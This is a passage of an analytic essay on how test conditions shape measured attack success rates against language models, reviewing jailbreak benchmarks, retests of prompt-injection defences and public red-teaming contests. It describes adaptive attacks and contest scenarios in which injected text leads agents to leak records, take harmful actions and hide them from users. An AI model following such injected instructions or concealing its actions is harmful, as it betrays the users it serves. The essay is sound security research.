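# How test conditions change measured AI vulnerability: attacker pay, rate limits, response time and tools

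## How test conditions change a measured attack rate

Red teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. The name comes from military war games, in which "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Computer security later borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a network. In AI the term is looser. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), generally agreed that red teaming involves acting as an adversary, and acknowledged that the field had no best practices for it. The target is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the red team tries to make it produce something its developer has forbidden.

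A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it should refuse, and the attacker is the user. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim of someone else, who hides instructions in an email or web page. An AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) reads those instructions while working for the user and follows them. Developers defend against both attacks with safeguards: training models to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning accounts that misuse the service.

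Before testing, a red team needs a threat model, which is a stated assumption about who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can spend. A CSET guide to red-teaming tools gives two examples. In the first, a company's AI assistant can send email and see private data, and outsiders who know something about the system want it to send them that data. In the second, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to an ordinary user, who acts on it and may be fined. The second case has no attacker, so a test designed for the first would reveal very little about it.

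Red teamers often report an attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts unless they name another denominator. That rate depends on the test conditions as well as the model, and four conditions matter most here. The first is how much attackers can earn. An assistant that can forward a payroll file may be worth weeks of a thief's effort, while a shop's chatbot that can at worst swear at a customer is worth only a few minutes. The second is the number of tries, which operators control with rate limits, or caps on how many requests an account may send in a given time. A chatbot that cuts off free accounts after thirty messages stops an attack that needs three hundred, unless the attacker opens more accounts. The third is response time, which limits how much checking a system can do. A voice assistant that must answer within a second has little time for another model to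 check its draft. The fourth is tools and computing power. An agent that can run code may carry out a break-in that the same model could only describe in a chat window.

### What the rate is a rate of

Suppose twenty people attack five agents, and each person gets ten tries at each agent. Five of the 1,000 tries succeed. Three people account for all five successes, and between them they break four of the five agents.

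The success rate is 0.5% per attempt, 15% per attacker and 80% per target, and all three figures are correct. An operator who wants to know how many bad messages will get past a filter needs the per-attempt rate, and a company about to release one of the agents should probably look most closely at the per-target rate.

Published jailbreak studies mostly count per target, where a "target" is a forbidden request and one success in any number of tries is enough. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much repeated tries can raise this count. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. When they sent each request once, none of three scoring methods found a success. They then sent each request 100 times, in the same words and with no jailbreak. A scoring model that looked for specific and convincing answers found at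 least one success for half of the requests. A cruder check, which only looks for stock refusal phrases, found at least one for all 50, although some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single try works. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. So:

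P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a p = 0.5% chance of success, about the rate in one public prize contest against AI agents, an attacker facing an unchanged model has about a 5% chance of succeeding within 10 tries, 39% within 100 and 92% within 500.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that p stays constant, but real attacks break both assumptions. An adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to the defence, learns from each refusal, so p may rise. But a model set to give its single most likely answer will keep giving the same refusal if the request doesn't change.

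Requests also differ in difficulty, so putting an average p into the formula tends to overstate the share that will eventually get through. An average p of 0.5% could mean that every request has a 0.5% chance of getting through on each try. It could also mean that one request in 200 always gets through and the other 199 never do, in which case 500 tries get no more requests through than one try does. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied the settings that control how random two Llama 2 models' answers are. The average chance of success on one try stayed near 20% for all but the most random settings, but the share of requests that got through at least once in 49 tries rose as randomness increased. This was because more requests had moved from a chance of practically zero to a chance slightly above it, and over 49 tries a small chance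 adds up.

A per-attempt rate, then, can't describe a persistent attacker without the number of tries and some idea of how evenly the successes are spread.

### When an attack pays

The same p gives a rough rule for whether an attack is worth attempting. An attacker needs 1/p tries on average to get one success. If each try costs c, attacking is profitable on average when the prize V exceeds c/p. At $1 a try and p = 0.5%, an attacker needs 200 tries on average, so V must exceed $200. A defence that halves p raises that threshold to $400. So does anything that doubles c, which includes the attacker's time, computing bills and the accounts lost to bans.

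Fixed costs complicate this rule because with them a cap on tries can turn a profitable attack into a losing one. Suppose the prize is $400 and the attacker must first spend $100 learning the system. With unlimited tries, the attacker spends an average of $200 on tries and makes an expected profit of $100. With a limit of 100 tries, the same flaw gives the attacker only a 39% chance of success and an average loss of about $21. The rule also assumes that attackers want money, can guess p, and get paid once. A jailbreak that keeps working can be sold or reused, which multiplies V, and someone who attacks out of curiosity or malice may not care about the money.

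Studies of jailbreaks rarely report anything like c. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, come closest, but they measure effort instead of money. They reason that each extra call to a deployed model gives its operator another chance to notice the attack and step in. They therefore score a success on the first call as 1, and a success after K further calls, out of a permitted N, as 1 − 0.2 × (K/N)². On three open models, this scoring lowered the result for an attack with up to 250 search steps from 46–54% to 39–45%. It did not change the result for a single-call attack.

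The third attack in Menon and Cheng's comparison shows a weakness in their discounted score. The attack always used all 20 of its allowed rounds and so always took the maximum penalty, which lowered its score by exactly a fifth on every model, from 60% to 48% on one of them. The researchers chose the size of that penalty without basing it on a measured chance of detection, and they leave the effectiveness of detection to later work. Reporting the number of calls beside the success rate is clearly a good idea, but the discounted score falls well short of measuring what an attack costs the attacker.

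### Tests that are too weak and tests that are too harsh

A test can give attackers more or less than they will have in deployment. If it gives them less time, fewer tries or poorer tools, it hides flaws. A red team with ten tries per target will miss a flaw that has a 0.5% chance of appearing on each try about 95 times in 100, while users of the released product will together make many thousands of tries. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. Lockpicks and rope suit a test of the building's locks, and personnel files suit a test of whether a smooth talker can get an employee to open the door. If the bank is worried about smooth talkers but gives its testers lockpicks, they may well fail to open the vault and leave the bank with unfounded confidence in its security.

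A test can also be harsher than deployment, for example by allowing 500 tries on a service that in practice shuts an account after ten. The resulting 92% attack rate reflects a real flaw but greatly overstates how often people would exploit it. A developer who takes the figure at face value may tighten the filters until they refuse harmless requests too.

A test that is too harsh is easier to correct for than one that is too weak. According to CSET's account of the workshop, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. If a test finds a flaw under harsh conditions, readers who know those conditions can give it less weight, but they cannot adjust for a flaw that a weak test missed. This favours erring on the harsh side, provided the tester records the conditions.

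Some changes in test conditions have little effect on the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, run with the EU AI Office and Australian testers, tested two open models on two sets of hacking tasks under varied settings. Doubling the token limit (the amount of text a model may process in one attempt) from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Removing a single tool or changing a single prompt made no significant difference. More randomness hurt one model's performance and left the other's largely unaffected. The testers warn that they had few models and limited statistical power, and that more capable models might make better use of a higher token limit. They also found that the models had run into bugs in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved by other routes, but the bugs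 may have caused some of the failures.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They compare these to a drug trial in which more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on an old one. Nobody would accept this as evidence that the new drug is better, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues think AI researchers make comparisons of this sort quite often.

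On their account, two attack rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, so that comparing them bears on the claim. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test must measure the quantity it is meant to measure. To check either condition, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and what resources and information the attacker has.

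Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is an earlier study that reported 89% success for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. The study scored its own attack on the best of 392 responses to each request, but the rival on a single response. If one try has a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98% of the time. The newer attack may still be better, but we can't tell from those two figures. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses very random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks that an earlier survey tested on the same model scored 88%. The two experiments used different judges, so the similar scores are only suggestive, but they make simple repetition a baseline that any clever attack ought to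 beat.

A test can also be invalid because of the requests it uses. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from that survey. They judged that one clearly violated the OpenAI policy it was meant to test, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high "attack" rate on such a list is weak evidence about a model's safety.

It can fail in the scoring too. Most studies use a program as the judge, and if α is the true success rate, the rate that such a judge reports will on average be:

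reported rate = (share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the same judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks 14 points safer only because the judge errs differently on it, and using the same judge for both systems does not prevent this.

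Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues give this some support. A translation-based attack scored 96.0% across three models when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a scoring model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected responses had only translated the request back into English. The number of attempts also mattered. Of two other attacks on that model, one scored 32 percentage points higher than the other when it could use up to 25 responses per request and the other could use one. It scored 50 points lower when both could use five. The researchers had also changed the structure of the search, so they cannot attribute the whole reversal to the number of responses.

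Nearly all of this evidence comes from small, old, open models, which researchers can query as often as they like. The effects may well differ in size on current commercial systems, but the argument is mostly arithmetic and does not depend on the model. It does not apply to red teams that only want to show that something can go wrong, since one example is enough for that and there is no rate to compare.

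### What 228 exercises allowed their attackers

Test conditions vary widely. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 conducted by people and 190 automated. Human attackers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Their pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by security professionals. Some exercises offered prizes, and some appealed to the wish to make AI safer. One exercise capped messages at 30 words, and another gave no points for attacks that took too many turns. Among the automated methods, one well-known attack stops at 20 queries, while others set no explicit limit and run until they succeed or stop improving. The review could draw only on public reports, some of which mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

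Feffer and colleagues then tested one condition, the wording of the instructions, and kept the attacker, its method and its settings the same. They took five real templates from companies, universities and a government institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model turned each set into 100 attacks and sent them to five open models, for 22,500 attacks in all. A judging model scored the 20,812 usable responses.

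| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / at a middle level / precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long text | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

All four features had statistically significant effects, and the main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as attacker and as target. The evidence for a causal effect is strongest for level of detail, which the researchers assigned themselves and which changed the rate by about two points. Examples and definitions, by contrast, came with the templates. Only two of the five templates contained examples, so the largest gap in the table compares those two with three that also differ in many other ways. Running more attacks would not remove this confound, which Feffer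 and colleagues acknowledge.

Even taken at face value, these shifts are small compared with the rise from 5% to 92% that repeated tries can produce in theory. The experiment doesn't show how the effects of pay or time limits would compare, because its attacker was a program, which can't be paid, and its resource limits were fixed.

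## Twelve published defences retested by stronger attackers

While Feffer and colleagues changed only the wording of the attackers' instructions, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) changed almost everything else about the attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The fourteen researchers, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the new tests used people and programs that could learn from each failure, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

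### The defences and their original tests

Three of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text, and RPO adds instructions that a program has tuned against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that scan text for signs of an attack and block any text they flag.

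The remaining two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

According to Nasr and colleagues, many developers test defences like these with a fixed list of attack texts that worked on some earlier model, and others run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and without adjusting it to the defence. AgentDojo, a popular set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, comes only with fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers reported that 2% of these succeeded against their defence. Data Sentinel's developers tried some attacks adapted to their defence and still reported almost no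 missed attacks.

### What the new attackers had

The main attack on the agent defences was a search program. One model generated attack texts, the program tried them on the target, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. The first model received those scores and the target's responses before generating more texts. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Against filters, it also received the filter's confidence score.

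For most of the other defences, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model on the results of its attempts. The attacking model had no safety training, and it received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. It had 32 sessions of five rounds for each sample. It succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98% of the time against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, it made the defended model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the rate expected with no defence.

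The search attack raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%. The table gives the search attack's results against the other agent defences on two commercial models, across 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A scenario counts as a success if any text the search tried worked. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed text | GPT-5 Mini: search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
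|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, four of the seven defences did little even against the fixed attack, which succeeded in 21% to 28% of scenarios, compared with 30% with no defence. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence, so a new filter tested on that model with that attack would have got a perfect score even if it did nothing.

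GPT-5 Mini also resisted the search better. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break it too, but they did not try one. They also conclude that prompting defences do not make a model more robust. The Spotlighting results fit that conclusion on three of the four models they tested, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75% without it. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

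### What explains the rise

The new attackers had more tries than the old ones, could learn from each try, and often knew how the defence worked or could see its internal scores. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences would break, so they did not vary these advantages one at a time. Some of their results still help to separate the effects of each advantage.

Knowing the defence seems to have mattered less than the other changes. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no defence to tailor the attack to, the search raised the success rate from 30% to 100%. The only direct test of knowledge used MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The fixed attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios, a search that knew nothing about MELON in 76%, and a search with full knowledge of the paper and its code in 95%. The success rate therefore rose 53 points without knowledge of the defence and another 19 with it.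 This test covered one defence on one model, and the search results varied a lot from run to run.

The effect of more tries is harder to separate from the effect of learning between them. On undefended Gemini, half of the searches had found a working text by about the 13th query. If each new text had an independent 30% chance of working, which was the fixed attack's rate, at least one of 13 would work 99% of the time, so learning isn't needed to explain the Gemini result. The GPT-5 Mini result is better evidence of learning, because the fixed attack never worked there and the search still broke 75% of scenarios. But several hundred varied texts written in advance might have done the same, and Nasr and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

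The attacker showed the clearest signs of learning when it attacked Data Sentinel. Its early attempts all scored badly, but midway through training it found a few texts that partly worked, then refined them into one that exploited details of the defence.

The other possible explanation is access to the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO a second time using gradients, which are calculations inside a model that show how to change an input to get a desired output. This attack scored 96%, slightly below the 98% for reinforcement learning, so gradients didn't help there. But the reinforcement learning attack also used the model's internal probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how well an ordinary customer would have done.

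### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Contestants typed an attack text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking, or that it might have a defence. The overall winner received $8,000. The shortest successful text on each challenge earned $200, which gave contestants a reason to continue after their first success. Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge, though for a few models the published success rate rounds to zero.

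For each defence in the contest, the organisers ran the same task with and without it. With MELON, a smaller share of submissions succeeded on five of six models, falling from 11.1% to 0.4% on one of them. That is a 96% reduction, but the defence still failed if a target counts as broken after one successful attack. With PromptGuard, the success rate was higher on five of six models, in one case 23.8% compared with 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to help attackers that much, so the gap may instead reflect who attempted each version and how often. Each of these comparisons also rests on a single task.

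People and the search program both attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined results of many people with one run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29, and the best of them succeeded in 75%, while the other two did worse than the program. The contest does show that a few hundred people competing for a prize could break these defences without privileged access.

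### The case for unrestricted attackers

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, who knows the defence and whose "computational budget is not artificially restricted". They trace this idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If a test relies on limits to the attacker's knowledge or resources, a low success rate may reflect those limits more than the strength of the defence.

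Nasr and colleagues accept that the amount of computation an attack needs can protect a system, as it does with ciphers that no existing computer could break. But they don't think a defence is protected in this way if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in a day. A decade of research on image classifiers supports their view, since researchers regularly broke published defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Because no test can prove a defence sound, they want developers to have tried as hard as possible to break their own defences and failed.

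The comparison with ciphers is imperfect, because Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what the enemy knows and doesn't specify how much computing power the enemy has. It also lets the defender keep a secret key, which most of the twelve defences don't have. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) follows the principle more closely by assuming an attacker who knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials.

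### The case for realistic attackers

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities, Meta and security companies start from what attackers do and treat cybercrime as a business. An attacker picks the cheapest method that works and gives up when the attack is no longer profitable. A defender should therefore estimate how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, then decide whether the countermeasure is worth its cost.

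Their main evidence comes from a company's detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about half of these pages and collected 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade it. They found simple changes to logos and company names, some of a kind phishers have used for decades, and no sign that anyone had computed gradients.

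Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's layered spam defences. One layer looks for automated behaviour and blocks anyone who sends many queries in a short time. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. An attack that searches through hundreds of tries and needs a score after each would struggle to get started against these defences.

Microsoft's red team reached similar conclusions after testing more than 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. In one video application, the weak point was an outdated piece of ordinary software rather than the model. They advise red teams to prioritise simple attacks on whole systems, since real adversaries are more likely to attempt those.

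They also raise what seems to me the most serious problem for worst-case testing. They cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an answer, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. An attacker with no limits would therefore break every model, and the results would not separate good defences from bad ones. A developer can still raise the cost of an attack, ideally until it is well above what the attacker stands to gain.

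Strong defences and strong tests also burden the defender. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks add a large overhead for little benefit in software that detects network intruders, because outsiders can't see inside such a system or query it freely. In *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of how to make agents resist injections, the strongest search attacks work well for testing, but they take hundreds of queries per task, which is too slow to produce the thousands of examples that training requires.

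### How each side answers the other

The phishing sample leaves out the most successful attacks, because Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages that left the detector unsure. If an attack had fooled the detector completely, it would have passed the page with confidence and no analyst would have seen it. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't be certain how the pages were made. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) gave the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

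Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on their own team's experience and give no overall success rates. Their finding also describes conditions in which simple attacks work. They say real adversaries avoid resource-intensive attacks because most models take few resources to jailbreak, so their finding is little evidence of what those adversaries would do if simple attacks stopped working.

Nasr and colleagues largely agree with their critics about gradients. They call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and used one against only a single defence. Their search worked with ordinary text, and where it succeeded on the agent defences, its median first success came after 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. Those counts leave out the work of building the search program. Apruzzese and colleagues use a 2021 phishing contest to warn that query counts can misrepresent an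 attacker's effort. The winning pair used only 320 queries but made their final submission on the last of 42 days, while a team that used 9,982 had probably automated most of the work.

Each side also concedes a lot. Nasr and colleagues say that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues think it is appropriate for researchers to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge, but reasonable for companies to deal with common threats first. They object to using Kerckhoffs's principle to dismiss defences that stop only less informed attackers, because those attackers are more likely.

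I think the papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A developer who publishes a 1% attack success rate as evidence of robustness is claiming that the defence holds against people who read the paper and try to get round it, so Nasr and colleagues are right to test it against such attackers. A company deciding what to fix next also needs to know what each attack costs and who would bother to carry it out, which their retest was not designed to measure.

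If one skilled person finds an attack and thousands copy it, the cost per use falls to almost nothing, and the cost of finding it no longer protects anyone. But Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that heavy use exposes an attack, in a 2022 exchange reprinted by Apruzzese and colleagues. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if anyone used them at scale. That may hold for malware, which security companies watch closely, but it helps less when an assistant can do the damage by forwarding a confidential file once.

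### Work in 2026

Several newer tests follow at least part of the retest's method. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests its own defence against an attacker who has a description of it, but allows only 200 evaluations per case. This limit may be less restrictive than it looks, because Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This result probably won't carry over to most of what the twelve defences attempt, because looking for a known secret in an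 answer is a much narrower job than recognising every harmful instruction.

Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that make the agent settle its plan before it reads any outside text. Most of their chosen attacks would have been certain to fail against these defences. Such defences suit only some tasks. One of them, CaMeL, solves 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with no successful injections, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites this result and similar ones for other defences that enforce limits outside the model. It notes that the developers again used fixed attacks, and that no one has yet retested these defences as Nasr and colleagues retested the others.

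The most direct follow-up is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, three of whom also worked on the 2025 retest. They note that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public contest run by the company Gray Swan succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then used teams of AI agents that share notes while they search for attacks. Every model they tested, including four versions of Gemini, resisted attacks less well as the attacker became more capable. This is a problem for the cost-based view, because an estimate of an attack's cost can go out of date with the next model release.

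The critics' objection about whole systems still applies, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini and so measured the model rather than the product. Their attackers also tried to trigger random, mostly harmless actions. The researchers chose these because a model may refuse a harmful action without detecting that the instruction came from an outsider. They argue that attackers could chain harmless actions together to cause harm.

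Developers outside the large laboratories would find it hard to repeat such a test, because most researchers who build adaptive attackers withhold them for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that others could freely run, and it rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models.

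## Public prize contests against AI agents

The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran alongside their search program is one of many. Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, has run 19 public contests since September 2024 in which people try to break AI models for money. Several governments and AI developers have backed them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues for such contests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to each target, so a security test has to keep changing too, and a crowd of competitors changes its methods without being told to.

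A contest's rules still decide what those people know, what they can see and what counts as a win.

### The spring 2025 contest

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, contestants had to make a medical clerk agent with access to patient records reveal another patient's file. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers contributed to the $171,800 prize pool. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, but they saw its responses immediately and could try again. An automated judge scored the attacks, and government experts ruled on appeals.

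*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 (about 3.5%) made an agent break its rules. Based on the counts Gray Swan (2025) published for each model, the rate ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Contestants broke every model in every scenario. The 22 models and 44 scenarios made 968 pairs, and each pair drew about 1,860 attempts on average. With that many attempts, even a flaw that appeared once in 500 tries would have about a 98% chance of appearing at least once.

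The best contestants did nearly as well on their own. The overall ranking counted distinct breaks, and the top five people tied at 924, so the organisers ranked them by speed. If each pair counted once, each of the five had broken 95% of the pairs. Counting only distinct breaks probably lowers the success rate per attempt, because contestants gain nothing by breaking the same pair twice and move on to pairs they have not managed to break.

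Zou and colleagues also report a much higher overall average of 12.7% per user session, with 5.7% for attacks that the user types and 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside material. A session may contain several attempts, which would explain at least part of the gap between 12.7% and 3.5%.

### From 3.5% to nearly 100%

After the contest, the researchers built a benchmark from the successful attacks. They put the attacks through a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pair of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. They then tried these attacks on 19 models. With one try per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten tries, the rate was close to 100% for most models.

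The success rate rises from 3.5% to between 20% and 60% because the benchmark leaves out the 96.5% of attempts that failed. Repeated attempts explain most of the remaining increase. If each attempt has a 40% chance of working, at least one of ten independent attempts will work 99% of the time. At the contest's original rate of 3.5%, at least one of ten would work only 30% of the time.

The result is partly circular, since most of the 19 models were targets in the contest and the benchmark contains attacks that had already succeeded against them. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are better evidence because those models were not in the contest, and the attacks worked well on them too.

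The 3.5% is therefore the success rate for an average attempt by a mixed crowd that was still working out what to do. The figure near 100% applies to an attacker who starts with a collection of texts that have already worked. Zou and colleagues planned to keep their leaderboard private to prevent misuse, so an outsider would have to build or buy such a collection. They also warn that OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, which may have inflated its measured rate, possibly because attackers had learned more by then.

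### The indirect prompt injection contest

Gray Swan's next large contest on agents, held in late 2025, covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario, a user asked an agent to do an ordinary task, such as summarizing urgent emails. The contestant controlled part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. To win, the contestant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and then give the user an answer that concealed it.

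Contestants made 271,588 attempts. They could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Because the judges saw only submissions, the 3.2% leaves out any success that a contestant overlooked or did not submit.

The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario those models faced, but against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37.

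Successful attacks on Opus were spread unevenly across scenarios. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against the model, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, or drew far fewer attempts.

Anthropic proposed the contest, commented on its design and had three models in it, which were among the hardest to break. The organisers made favouritism harder by giving each contestant a different set of random names for the models. Most models were each attacked by 130 to 160 people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it.

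### How the contest differed from deployment

Attacking the agents in this contest was easier in some ways than attacking a real product, and harder in others. The table lists the main differences and the probable effect of each on the measured rate. For most of them, the direction of the effect is a judgement, because the organisers did not vary these conditions one at a time.

| In the contest | In deployment | Probable effect on the rate |
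|---|---|---|
| Attackers read the conversation that came before the injection | Attackers usually see little or none of it | Raises it |
| Attackers know the exact action they need, including its details | Attackers must find out which tools, files and messages exist | Raises it |
| Attackers see the agent's response and try again | Attackers may get no reply, unless they practise on their own account | Raises it |
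| Developers switch off their filters | Many products use filters | Raises it |
| Ten of the 13 models run with thinking disabled | Many users leave thinking on | Probably raises it |
| Attackers control one fixed part of one source | Attackers can plant text in many places | Lowers it |
| The attack must work within one turn | Attackers can follow up over several turns | Lowers it |
| In 34 of 41 scenarios, the agent must also conceal the attack | Some attackers don't mind if the user finds out | Lowers it |
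| A few hundred people compete for three weeks | Attackers can take months or automate the search | Lowers it |

The published figures let us estimate the effect of only one rule, the concealment rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer also passed the concealment test in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported rate of 8.5%. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its final answer passed the test about 24% of the time. Without the concealment rule, Gemini's rate would have roughly doubled and Opus's would have risen from 0.5% to about 2%. These higher rates are the relevant ones for a thief who wants one irreversible payment.

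There is little evidence on whether thinking makes a model harder to break. When Dziemian and colleagues later ran a set of previously successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with thinking on and 35% with it off. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had thinking on throughout the contest and was the easiest model to break.

Attack success may also depend on how closely a scenario resembles real work. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that used simulated business and household tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. The organisers built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, and they suspect that models resist attacks better in situations that look like their safety training. If that is right, artificial scenarios raise the success rate. But coding tasks differ from shopping or email in many other ways, so the comparison only weakly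 supports the idea.

### Whether the result is an upper bound

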